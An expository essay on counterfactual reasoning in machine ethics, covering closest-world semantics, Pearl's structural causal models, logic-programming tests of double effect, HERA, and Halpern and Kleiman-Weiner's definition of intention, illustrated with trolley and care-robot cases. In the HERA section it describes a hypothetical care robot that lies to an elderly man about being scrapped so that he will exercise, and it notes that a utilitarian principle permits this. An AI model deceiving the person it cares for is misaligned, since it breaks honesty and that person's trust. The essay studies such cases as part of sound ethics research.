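# Counterfactual reasoning in machine ethics: what an agent could have done differently and whether it is to blame

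## Counterfactual conditionals, permissibility and blame

Machine ethics is the study of how to give artificial agents the capacity to make moral decisions. Some researchers base that capacity on counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would have been true if something had been different, such as "If the driver had braked, the cyclist would have lived." People often use such statements to decide whether somebody acted wrongly or deserves blame, and several formal definitions now exist that a program could use to make the same judgments. These definitions conflict, and an invented example, the care-robot case, shows where they disagree.

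### The care-robot case

A robot watching over a hospital ward at night detects that a patient is getting out of bed. It can call a nurse, which would wake the other patients, or stay silent. It stays silent to avoid waking them, and the patient falls and is injured.

A patient in this condition who gets up unaided falls with probability 0.1. A nurse is free with probability 0.7, independently of how steady the patient is. If the robot calls and a nurse is free, the nurse arrives in time and prevents the fall. If the robot calls and every nurse is busy, the call wakes the ward and changes nothing else.

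Four questions about the robot's silence are easy to confuse. Was it permissible for an agent in the robot's position to stay silent? Did the silence cause the injury? Did the robot intend the injury, or only accept the risk of it to keep the ward quiet? Does the robot deserve blame, and if so, how much?

An agent can cause a harm without being to blame for it. In the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. Pulling the lever causes that one death, yet most people find it reasonable, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) point out in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. The care-robot case can show the reverse, blame without causation. Suppose every nurse was busy that night. The robot's silence then made no difference to the fall, but the robot did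 not know this, and it took the same risk with the patient as it would have if a nurse had been free. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report general agreement that moral responsibility has to combine causation, blameworthiness and intention, and they define each separately.

The judgement also depends on when it is made. Before the act, an agent must choose using only its epistemic state, which consists of its probabilities over possible situations and its utilities. After the act, an investigator knows that the patient fell and may learn much more. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base blameworthiness on the agent's probabilities before the act. The but-for test of causation, set out below, is applied after the fall has happened.

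### The closest possible world

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the robot had called, because it did not call. The "if" of elementary logic doesn't help, because it makes every conditional with a false first clause true, including both "if the robot had called, the patient would have fallen" and "if the robot had called, the patient would not have fallen". Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, took a better procedure from a suggestion by the philosopher F. P. Ramsey: you add the first clause to your beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and see whether the second clause is then true. Stalnaker turned this into a truth condition, on which a conditional is true if its second clause is true in the possible world where the first clause is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual one. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, dropped the assumption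 that a single closest world always exists. On his version, a counterfactual is true if some world where both clauses hold is closer to ours than any world where the first holds and the second fails, or, trivially, if the first clause is impossible. His best-known example, which Arregui (2025) quotes in *Counterfactuals*, is that kangaroos without tails would topple over: we picture a world as much like ours as the missing tails permit. So if a nurse was in fact free on the night of the fall, then in the closest world where the robot calls, the nurse comes and the patient does not fall. If all the nurses were busy, the call wakes the ward and the patient still falls.

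Whether a counterfactual is true depends on which worlds count as close to ours. Kit Fine raised a difficulty with this in 1975, using an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) retells. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. The same problem arises in the ward if we imagine that the robot calls but a wire fails, so everyone sleeps on and the patient falls. Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. Avoiding large violations of natural law comes first, then matching particular facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small violations, while approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The failed wire requires an extra small violation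 and adds only approximate resemblance, so that world is not the closest. But the ranking has trouble with other cases. Suppose you decline to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and a friend remarks that you would have won. The remark sounds right, but it assumes the coin would still have landed heads, even though the toss came after you declined. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such examples.

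Lewis thought the vagueness of similarity between possible worlds matched the vagueness of counterfactuals themselves. Philosophers may be able to tolerate some of this vagueness, but a programmer needs a definition precise enough to implement.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied it. A structural causal model, as Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, defines it, is a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on others, plus background factors set from outside. For the care-robot case the background factors are S (1 if the patient is unsteady enough to fall unaided, otherwise 0), F (1 if a nurse is free) and D (whatever in the robot's program and sensor readings settles its choice). Four equations do the rest:

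- C = D: the robot calls or stays silent as its program dictates.
- W = C: the ward wakes if the robot calls.
- N = C × F: a nurse arrives if the robot calls and a nurse is free.
- H = S × (1 − N): harm follows if the patient is unsteady and no nurse arrives.

The equations run in one direction. The nurse's arrival settles whether the patient falls, and the fall does not settle whether the nurse arrived.

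An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. To suppose that the robot had called, one replaces C = D with C = 1. Under the other three equations, N then equals F and H equals S × (1 − F). In Pearl's notation, Y<sub>x</sub>(u) is the value Y would have had in background situation u if X had been x. It is defined as the solution for Y in situation u after the equation for X is replaced with X = x.

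The definition avoids the problem of the failed wire, because setting C = 1 does not make any wire fail in the modified model. Pearl shows that his procedure can be read as a closest-world theory in which worlds with the same history count as equally close, but he treats the mechanisms as basic and similarity as an afterthought. But someone has to write the equations, and whoever wrote these decided that a free nurse always arrives in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether such equations can be understood without already relying on counterfactuals, and notes that most versions of the theory handle only conditionals with simple first clauses.

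### Abduction, action and prediction

When background factors are uncertain, Pearl computes the probability of a counterfactual in three steps. The first, abduction, updates the probabilities of the background factors on the evidence. In general, abduction means inferring the background facts that best explain what was observed. The second step, action, modifies the model by making the intervention. The third, prediction, uses the updated probabilities to compute the result in the modified model. Four background situations matter in the care-robot case.

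| Background situation | Probability before the act | If the robot stays silent | If the robot calls | Probability given the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady patient, nurse free | 0.07 | Fall | No fall | 0.7 |
| Unsteady patient, no nurse free | 0.03 | Fall | Fall | 0.3 |
| Steady patient, nurse free | 0.63 | No fall | No fall | 0 |
| Steady patient, no nurse free | 0.27 | No fall | No fall | 0 |

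The robot stayed silent and the patient fell. In the abduction step, we use this evidence to rule out both situations with a steady patient and rescale the probabilities of the other two from 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.7 and 0.3. The fall doesn't change the probability that a nurse was free, because nobody called one. In the action step, we replace the equation for C with C = 1. In the prediction step, the patient is safe exactly when a nurse was free, so the chance that a call would have prevented this fall is 0.7.

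Skipping the action step and treating "the robot called" as one more piece of evidence would be a mistake, because it would assess an indicative conditional instead of a counterfactual one. Anyone who knows that the patient fell, and then hears that the robot did call, should conclude that no nurse was free. This reasoning is right for "if the robot called, no nurse was free", which is about what in fact happened. Pearl illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because Kennedy's death is taken as given only in the first sentence.

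Before the act there is no fall to reason back from, so the calculation is shorter. If the robot stays silent, the risk of a fall is 0.1. Calling a nurse lowers it to 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, a reduction of 0.07. The patient is unsteady and a nurse is free on a fraction 0.07 of all such nights, and on 0.7 of those that end in a fall. Once the investigator checks the staff roster, the 0.7 becomes 1 if a nurse was free and 0 if not. The 0.07 doesn't change, because the robot had no roster to check.

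A decision needs the forward-looking figures. Pearl's rule for a rational agent is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, weighting each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent intervened to perform that act. Let w be the badness of waking the ward and h the badness of the injury. The expected badness of silence is 0.1h and that of a call is w + 0.03h, so calling is better whenever w is less than 0.07h, which means the injury is more than about fourteen times as bad as waking the ward. It is a further moral question whether an act that fails this comparison is therefore impermissible, and some of the accounts below answer it without adding up harms.

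The backward-looking figure, 0.7, is harder to check against data. A hospital could have its robots call at random over many nights and so learn the two risks, 0.1 without a call and 0.03 with one. It could not rerun one patient's night with and without the call, a limit that Pearl illustrates with patients who recover after treatment and might have recovered anyway. In a hypothetical second ward, a nurse is always free and a call saves every patient who would have fallen, but the alarm startles 3 patients in 100, all otherwise safe, into a fall before help arrives. A trial there would give the same two risks, yet a call would certainly have prevented any fall that happened without one. Deriving 0.7 from the two risks requires the assumption, built into the equations, that a call never makes anybody fall.

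In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya carry out the same three steps without probabilities, using logical rules that make a counterfactual either valid or not. Their example is a forest fire that either lightning from a storm or a barbecue could have started. The counterfactual "had there been no lightning, there would have been no fire" is valid if the program explains the evidence by a storm and no barbecue, but not if it explains the evidence by both. The choice of explanation therefore matters much more than in Pearl's version, which keeps every explanation and weights it by its probability. In the care-robot case, such a program would need a fact or an assumption about whether a nurse was free before it could conclude that a call would have prevented the fall.

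### The but-for test and the principle of alternative possibilities

Two older ideas connect these calculations to responsibility. One is the but-for test, by which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. In Lewis's philosophical version, an event e depends causally on an event c if e would not have occurred had c not occurred. The robot's option set (the acts that the model treats as open to it at the time of choice) contains only calling and staying silent, so if the robot had not stayed silent, it would have called. On any particular night when it stayed silent and the patient fell, the silence therefore caused the fall by this test if a nurse was free, and did not otherwise. Someone who knows only that the patient fell should assign a probability of 0.7 to the silence having caused the fall.

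Lewis held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. A chain of events, each dependent on the one before, can link a cause to an effect that would have happened even without that cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple counterfactual analysis of causation, in part because the but-for test fails when a second cause would otherwise have produced the same harm.

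The other idea concerns the agent. Under the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is responsible for an act only if he or she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) identifies the principle in everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it". The principle gives only a necessary condition, so a person who could have done otherwise may still be blameless. Harry Frankfurt set out to refute it in 1969, as *Frankfurt counter-example defused* recounts.

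An agent can pass the but-for test and still fail the principle's condition. Setting C = 1 overrides the equation for the robot's choice, whatever that equation was, so the intervention shows what would have followed from a call but not whether the robot could have made one. "If the robot had called, the patient would have been safe" can therefore be true of a machine whose program would have kept it silent on every possible night. Pearl describes the Oswald sentence in much the same way, as a rerun of history in which Oswald holds his fire "for some unknown reason".

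### Why machine ethics took up counterfactuals

Pereira and Saptawijaya start from the observation that people examining a moral decision ask what they should have done instead. The answers help them correct their conduct, weigh alternatives before the next choice and justify it afterwards. Psychologists had studied this in experiments, but machine ethics, in their view, had explored it only to a limited extent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a more practical motive, which is that autonomous vehicles and other artificial agents now act with people or on their behalf and will need some way to evaluate moral responsibility. Pearl suggests that his theory could be used to teach robots to converse in counterfactuals and eventually to understand responsibility and regret.

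That last step remains a hope, and the three-step procedure is far from achieving it because it only returns the number 0.7. Reaching a verdict on the robot also requires a moral definition that uses this number or some other counterfactual.

Accounts of permissibility and blame differ in which counterfactual they use. Pereira and Saptawijaya judge an act impermissible if its goal would have failed without the harm, because the harm was then a means to the goal rather than a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold, roughly, that an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. For blameworthiness, they measure how much less likely another act would have made the outcome, and take into account how burdensome that act would have been for the agent. On a causal account, an agent is to blame for a harm that it caused and should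 have foreseen. On a strategic account, blame depends on whether the agent could have prevented the outcome by following some strategy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation it may meet. Philosophers who side with Frankfurt deny that blame requires any alternative, and judge it by what actually led the agent to act.

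## Permissibility tested by whether the harm was needed for the goal

The doctrine of double effect, which Thomas Aquinas introduced when he discussed killing in self-defence, concerns acts that do both good and harm. In its current form, an act that harms someone can be permissible if the harm is a side effect of bringing about something good, but not if the agent intends the harm as a means to that good. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts the trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. His death is a side effect, because the five would have survived even if the side track had been empty. In a variant, a bystander shoves a heavy man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the shove saves the five only because the trolley hits the man, so it is impermissible under the doctrine.

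Pereira and Saptawijaya use a counterfactual to distinguish a means from a side effect. Suppose an agent performs act A to reach goal G, and A has a morally wrong effect E. If the counterfactual "if E had not happened, G would not have happened" is true, E was a means to G and A is impermissible; if it is false, E was a side effect and A is permissible. Unlike the but-for test, which checks whether the harm would have happened without the act, this test keeps the act fixed and checks whether the goal would have been reached without the harm.

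Pereira and Saptawijaya evaluate the sentence from the standpoint of the agent who performs the act, not an observer. They aim to show that a program can express the doctrine and reach the verdicts philosophers have argued for. In a fuller version of the work, *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, they add that they are not defending the doctrine, on which philosophers disagree.

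### Logic programs

A logic program is a list of rules of the form "H ← B", which means "H if B". B can contain several conditions separated by commas, and all of them must hold. A rule with nothing after the arrow is a fact. Pereira and Saptawijaya also use the arrow to show the direction of causation, so the rules serve the same purpose as the equations in a structural causal model.

Conditions can contain the word "not", which stands for default negation. The condition "not strike" holds when the program cannot establish that there is a strike. A conclusion that rests on default negation is provisional, because someone may later add the fact that there is a strike. The version of logic programming that Pereira and Saptawijaya use also leaves some statements undefined. If the only rules are "a ← not b" and "b ← not a", neither a nor b is true or false.

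An abducible is a statement that is not the conclusion of any rule and that the program may assume true or false to explain an observation. Pereira and Saptawijaya give the example of a library that closes at weekends, and on weekdays when the librarians are absent, which happens during a strike. Given that the library is closed, the program finds two explanations: it is the weekend, or it is a weekday and there is a strike. If the librarians are also absent during renovations, a weekday renovation is a third explanation. If the city allows renovations only at weekends, the programmer can rule out this third explanation by adding an integrity constraint, which specifies statements that must not hold together. In the moral examples, the abducibles are the acts open to the agent.

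### Explaining, intervening and checking

A rule alone is not enough to evaluate a counterfactual, because "b ← a" does not specify what happens without a. The program therefore needs an intervention, and the procedure follows Pearl's three steps.

The abduction step starts by collecting what was observed. The question "if the harm had not happened, would the goal have failed?" presupposes that the harm happened and the goal succeeded, so both count as observations, along with anything else known about the case. The program finds abducibles that explain the observations and adds those abducibles to its facts. If several explanations fit, constraints or preferences have to select one.

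The action step adds two switches, make(B) and make_not(B), for each statement B in the first clause. It adds the rule "B ← make(B)" to the program and the condition "not make_not(B)" to every existing rule that concludes B. With both switches off, the existing rules work as before, because nothing establishes make_not(B). Turning on make_not(B) blocks those rules, making B false. If make(B) is turned on instead, B is true whatever the other rules imply. If no existing rule concludes B, as when B is one of the agent's acts, the step also adds "B ← not make_not(B)".

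In the prediction step, one checks whether the second clause now holds and no integrity constraint fails. If so, the counterfactual is valid.

Adding switches keeps the rules for B in the program. Deleting them would be simpler, but the supposition is temporary, and the program may need those rules again to justify its answer. QUALM, Pereira and Saptawijaya's prototype, handles the supposition with time stamps. The facts enter at time 1, the supposition at 1.01 and its cancellation at 1.02, while the present stays at time 2.

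### Terror bombing and tactical bombing

Pereira and Saptawijaya take their main pair of cases from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In terror bombing, an air force bombs civilians in order to terrorise the enemy into ending the war. In tactical bombing, it bombs a military target whose destruction will end the war, and foresees that the bombs will kill the same number of civilians nearby. Terror bombing has four rules:

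- War ends ← enemy terrorised
- Enemy terrorised ← civilians killed
- Civilians killed ← civilian target bombed
- Civilian target bombed ← terror bombing

The test sentence is "if the civilians had not died, the war would not have ended". The observations are the deaths and the end of the war, and their only explanation is the abducible "terror bombing". The third rule becomes "civilians killed ← civilian target bombed, not make_not(civilians killed)", and turning on make_not(civilians killed) blocks this rule. In the modified program the bombs still fall but no civilians die, so the enemy is not terrorised and the war continues. The test sentence is therefore valid, and terror bombing is impermissible because the deaths were a means to ending the war.

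Tactical bombing has three rules:

- War ends ← military target destroyed
- Military target destroyed ← tactical bombing
- Civilians killed ← tactical bombing

The same switch now blocks the last rule but not the other two. The target is still destroyed and the war still ends, so the test sentence is not valid. The deaths were therefore a side effect, and tactical bombing is permissible. Neither program refers to the numbers killed or to what the pilots wanted. The verdicts differ only because a chain of rules leads from the deaths to the end of the war in one program but not the other.

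### Loop, Loop-Push and the doctrine of triple effect

In the Loop case, which comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, the side track curves back towards the five. A heavy man sits on it, and his body will stop the trolley if the bystander diverts it. The program has three rules and a fact:

- Five saved ← man hit
- Man hit ← trolley on side track, man on side track
- Trolley on side track ← trolley diverted
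- Man on side track

The counterfactual "if the trolley had missed the man, the five would not have been saved" is valid, because setting "man hit" to false makes "five saved" false. Diverting the trolley is therefore impermissible under double effect. Yet Pereira and Saptawijaya report that most moral philosophers find it permissible, and they cite a psychological study in which 56% of respondents did too.

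The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to accommodate this case. It distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur. A bystander might divert the trolley because it will hit the man, in that diverting it would otherwise be pointless, but not in order to hit him. Under the doctrine, it can be permissible to act because a harm will occur, though it is still impermissible to act in order to cause it.

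To capture this, Pereira and Saptawijaya add a second counterfactual, "if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him", which presupposes that somebody did push him. In Loop, pushing is neither a fact nor an abducible, so abduction yields no explanation for a push and the counterfactual is not valid. The man was already on the track, so nobody had to put him in the trolley's way.

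In Loop-Push, the looping track is empty at first, and the bystander both diverts the trolley and pushes a man onto the track. The rule "man on side track ← man pushed" replaces the fact "man on side track", and pushing becomes an abducible. The explanation now includes both acts. Without the push, the side track is empty and the trolley hits nobody, so the second counterfactual is valid.

| Case | "If the trolley had missed the man, the five would have died" | "If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would have missed him" | Double effect | Triple effect |
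|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Valid | Not valid | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Loop-Push | Valid | Valid | Impermissible | Impermissible |

These verdicts match Kamm's, but the program reaches them differently. Her distinction concerns the agent's reason for diverting the trolley, and no rule in the program represents a reason. The program would permit a bystander in Loop to divert the trolley whether he did it in order to crush the man or regretted crushing him.

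The verdict can also depend on how the act is described. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira imagine that the man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley, so the bystander pushes a heavy cart onto the track, unaware that a heavy man is inside. They argue that the trolley's hitting this man is instrumental to the rescue but permissible under triple effect, because the trolley would still have hit him if the bystander had not pushed him, since the cart carried him there. But this would also be true if the bystander had known he was inside. Under the rules as printed, the cart is also heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself, so hitting the man is not needed for the rescue and pushing the cart already passes the test for double effect.

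### HERA

Two other groups have built double effect into software. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library that judges a robot's options under several moral principles, among them utilitarianism and double effect. They think that a robot should know more than one principle, partly so that it can hesitate and ask a human when the principles disagree. The library takes a structural causal model with yes-or-no variables and adds a utility for each act and consequence and a list of what the agent intends by each act. Under its version of double effect, an act is permissible if it meets five conditions:

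- The act itself is good or neutral.
- The agent intends no bad consequence.
- The agent intends at least one good consequence.
- No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
- The act's direct consequences have a positive total utility.

HERA uses counterfactuals to decide whether one consequence is a means to another. It is if both occur and an intervention that removes the first also removes the second. Pereira and Saptawijaya use the same test. HERA also uses the but-for test to decide what counts as a direct consequence of the act. Compared with their approach, HERA mainly adds conditions on intention and a requirement of proportion. Without the latter, an agent could kill a thousand people as a side effect of achieving a trivial good and still pass the test. An earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya used no counterfactuals but did weigh outcomes. It first ruled out intentional killing,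 then chose the remaining option with the fewest deaths.

Lindner and colleagues test their conditions on a robot that cares for an elderly man, Mr. Smith, who will not exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The false belief has utility −1 and his health has utility +5. The robot intends only his health, so the lie meets the conditions on intention and proportion. It fails the condition that the harm must not be a means to the goal, because Mr. Smith would not have exercised without the false belief. The utilitarian principle permits the lie.

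In their boat case, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, which saves the other three. Surprisingly, double effect as HERA defines it permits this, because his death is overdetermined. He would have drowned with the others anyway, so throwing him overboard was not a but-for cause of his death.

Lindner later worked with others on checking whole sequences of actions this way. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on that work to explain verdicts. For example, it identifies the badness of lying as the necessary and sufficient reason a plan is impermissible.

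### Automated double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a richer logic, with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They argue that simpler logics lead to false conclusions about such states. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know who the owner is. A logic that treats knowledge as an ordinary relation lets one substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer.

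Their clauses resemble HERA's. The act must not be forbidden, its net utility must exceed a threshold, the agent must intend good effects and no bad ones, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. A bad effect counts as a means if the good effect no longer follows after every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the harm is removed from the program. In their simulations, a trolley threatens two people. When the agent can switch it onto a track where a third person stands, the two are still safe after the formulas about that person are removed, so the death is a side effect. When the agent can only push the third person in front of the trolley, removing those formulas leaves nothing to stop it, so the death is a means. The theorem prover checked this clause in 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

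The deletion test concerns what would have happened if the victim had not existed, so it resembles a counterfactual, but the software has no general method for evaluating counterfactuals. Such a method is needed for one further clause, which requires that the agent would rather have been in a situation where it did not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave this clause out of their program because it is difficult. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) presents a logic meant to make formalising the clause possible.

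They also argue that a verifier needs to know an agent's intentions. Suppose two self-driving systems must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one of them would have killed dogs whenever it could, only the other complies with double effect, even though their acts and utility functions are the same. A verifier therefore cannot check a system that reveals only its actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, by contrast, define intention partly by the agent's utilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had argued a year earlier that one cannot always derive intentions from utilities, since most people would value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it, because they think they can't.

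### What the hand-written rules decide

Programmers write the rules in all three systems, and small choices in those rules can reverse a verdict. For example, a programmer could add the rule "man dies ← man hit" to the Loop program and enter the death, instead of the collision, as the morally wrong effect. The program would then test the counterfactual "if the man had not died, the five would not have been saved". This counterfactual is not valid, because the man would have stopped the trolley even if he had survived the collision. Double effect would therefore permit diverting the trolley and, by the same reasoning, pushing somebody off the footbridge. HERA's boat model has a similar structure, since its equations make the boat's fate depend on throwing the man overboard and not on his death.

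Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's deletion test avoids this problem because it removes the man along with his death, but it can remove too much. In one of their examples, someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks. Deleting everything involved in the hitting also deletes the window, so the window fails to break for a reason unrelated to the blow.

Pereira and Saptawijaya can fairly reply that their test needs less hand-crafting than the program that ruled out intentional killing, since the programmer had to define that term afresh for each case. They also propose a way of correcting rules. Suppose a program contains the rule "lamp on ← switch on", and somebody supplies the counterfactual that the lamp would not be on if the bulb had not worked. The program can then add a working bulb to the rule as a condition. People could refine moral rules in the same way, by supplying counterfactuals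 they already accept. That would help with missing causal facts, but it would not settle whether the wrong in Loop is the collision or the death.

### The absence of probabilities

The logic has no probabilities, so whichever explanation the program adopts counts as certain. Pereira and Saptawijaya defend this by arguing that people making moral judgements do not calculate probabilities and often don't have them. They suggest that when several explanations fit, one could evaluate the counterfactual under each. A sceptical reasoner would then accept the counterfactual only if it held under all the explanations, and a credulous one would accept it if it held under at least one.

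Saptawijaya and Pereira also describe a program that does use probabilities. In its example, a jury knows that a man fell from a footbridge and died, and that the defendant was on the bridge, but nobody saw a push. The probability that the defendant shoved the man intentionally depends on whether the defendant was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. The program returns a guilty verdict only if that probability reaches 0.95. It handles uncertainty about what the defendant did and intended, but not about whether a harm was needed for a goal.

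They come closer to that question with a version of Loop set in fog. The bystander can see only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. The program therefore counts the five as safe once the trolley leaves the main track, so the man's death is a side effect and diverting is permissible. When the fog lifts and the bystander sees the loop, the same test makes diverting impermissible. The verdict depends on what the agent believes, as it should if the test is to guide choices, but the agent is certain in both cases. The test gives no verdict for a bystander who thinks it 50% likely that the track loops. One could use Pearl's three steps to calculate the probability that the harm was needed, but the doctrine sets no threshold above which a harm counts as a means.

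HERA represents uncertainty only about values. In one example, the robot does not know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, and it begins with a credence of 0.5 that baking is permissible under double effect and the same credence that killing is. After it observes somebody praising a cake and somebody condemning a death, its credence rises to 0.8 for baking and falls to 0.2 for killing. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions for future work.

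### A means with a backup

An agent can use a harm as a means and still pass the counterfactual test if something else would have achieved the goal. Suppose the air force in the terror-bombing case plans to invade if the bombing fails to terrorise the enemy, and that an invasion would also end the war. The rules "invasion ← not enemy terrorised" and "war ends ← invasion" express this. The bombing works, so the invasion never takes place. If the civilians had not died, the enemy would not have been terrorised, the invasion would have gone ahead and the war would still have ended. The test sentence is therefore not valid, and the contingency plan makes terror bombing permissible under the test.

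The counterfactual about lightning in the forest-fire example fails in the same way because of the barbecue. Pereira and Saptawijaya discuss one moral case of this kind, in which two allied countries bomb civilians together and either country's killings would have been enough to terrorise the enemy. They treat the bombing as a joint act and test whether the war would not have ended if neither country had killed civilians. This counterfactual is valid, so the joint bombing is impermissible.

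Joint suppositions need a limit, however. In the invasion case, terror bombing becomes impermissible again if one supposes that no civilians died and no invasion took place. But one could equally suppose, in the tactical case, that no civilians died and the bombs missed the military target. The war would then not have ended, so tactical bombing would be impermissible too.

A better repair is to hold other events as they actually were when supposing that the deaths did not occur. There was no invasion, so without the deaths there is still no invasion, and the war continues. In the tactical case, the bombs did destroy the military target, so without the deaths the target is still destroyed, and the war ends. Both verdicts are right. Halpern's fuller definitions of causation allow events to be held fixed in this way, and Lindner and colleagues mention such definitions but set them aside as irrelevant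 to their purposes. Holding events fixed does not solve the allied case when each country is tested separately, because the ally's killings really happened, so that case still needs the joint supposition.

Another option is to avoid counterfactuals and look at how the agent actually reached the goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that Berreby and colleagues modelled double effect in 2015 using logic programming without counterfactuals. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a definition for planning software, under which an effect is a means to a later one if an earlier step of the plan required it. An unused backup doesn't change the result of that test, but the definition is too broad because whatever an early step requires counts as a means to everything that later steps achieve. Pereira and Saptawijaya mention a similar device, the inspection point, which checks whether the program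 has already assumed something for another purpose, without itself making the assumption. They suggest that it could replace or supplement counterfactuals in distinguishing causes from side effects.

### The care-robot case

The robot's goal was a quiet ward, and the ward would have been just as quiet if the patient had not been hurt. The injury was therefore a side effect, so silence is permissible on Pereira and Saptawijaya's test, whether or not a nurse was free and however likely the fall was. If silence counts as refraining from a call, HERA gives no clear verdict, because Lindner and colleagues mark double effect as "not applicable" to refraining in their table of results but call refraining permissible in the text. If silence counts as an act in its own right, HERA's requirement of proportion makes it impermissible when a call would have prevented the fall and the injury is worse than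 waking the ward.

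## Intention tested by what the agent would have done if its act had changed nothing

Pereira and Saptawijaya keep the act, remove the harm and check whether the agent would still have reached its goal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead suppose that the harm would have happened whatever the agent did, and check whether the agent would still have had a reason to act. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate this idea with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would not start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so its destruction is a side effect.

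### The definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility, because this lets them work out what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. They count an act as intended if the agent had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. The first condition rules out intention in an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. He had no other option at that moment, so he did not intend to let go.

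Intending an outcome is more complicated. Let U(a) be the expected utility of act a. Let U(b; O<sub>a</sub>) be the expected utility of another act b when an intervention gives each variable in the set O the value it would have had under a. The reference set contains the acts with which we compare a. If the agent has only two options, it contains just the other one. An agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

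- U(a) ≤ U(b; O′<sub>a</sub>) for at least one act b in the reference set. Once O′ is settled, some other act is at least as good.
- U(a) > U(b; O*<sub>a</sub>) for every act b in the reference set and every smaller set O* contained in O′. If only some of O′ is settled, a is still the better choice.

The smaller sets include the empty set, so the act a must be strictly better than its alternatives to begin with. An agent that is indifferent between two acts therefore intends no outcome by choosing one of them.

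An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value that results. Suppose a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a value only if it thinks that value is possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility.

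### Louis, Rufus and Sibella

Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. To Louis, Rufus's death is worth 100, Sibella's death is worth 0, and going to jail is worth −200. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no probabilities, so we will assume the bomb is certain to kill both and Louis has a 10% chance of going to jail. Planting the bomb then has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80.

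In a second version, Louis wants both of them dead, and each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. The table gives the value of not planting it when one or both deaths will happen anyway.

| Deaths settled in advance | Value of not planting if only Rufus's death matters | Value of not planting if each death is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
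| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, settling Rufus's death is enough to make Louis stay at home, because 100 is more than 80, but settling Sibella's is not. Settling both deaths would also keep him at home, but that set isn't minimal, since Rufus's death is enough by itself. Louis therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

The second version is a counterexample to the simple rule that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had that outcome been going to happen anyway. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, because planting it is worth 80 to him and staying home is worth 50. He would also plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were about to die, so the simple rule implies that he intends neither death. Under the full definition, he intends both, because he would stay home only if both deaths were going to happen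 anyway. The difficulty resembles overdetermination, but with two sufficient reasons instead of two sufficient causes. It disappears if the chance of jail rises to 30%. If either death were going to happen anyway, planting the bomb would then be worth only 40, and Louis would stay home.

Lawyers would call this direct intent. They also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects the agent was almost certain to cause. By that wider definition, Louis intends to kill Sibella even in the first version, and Bob intends to destroy Alice's car.

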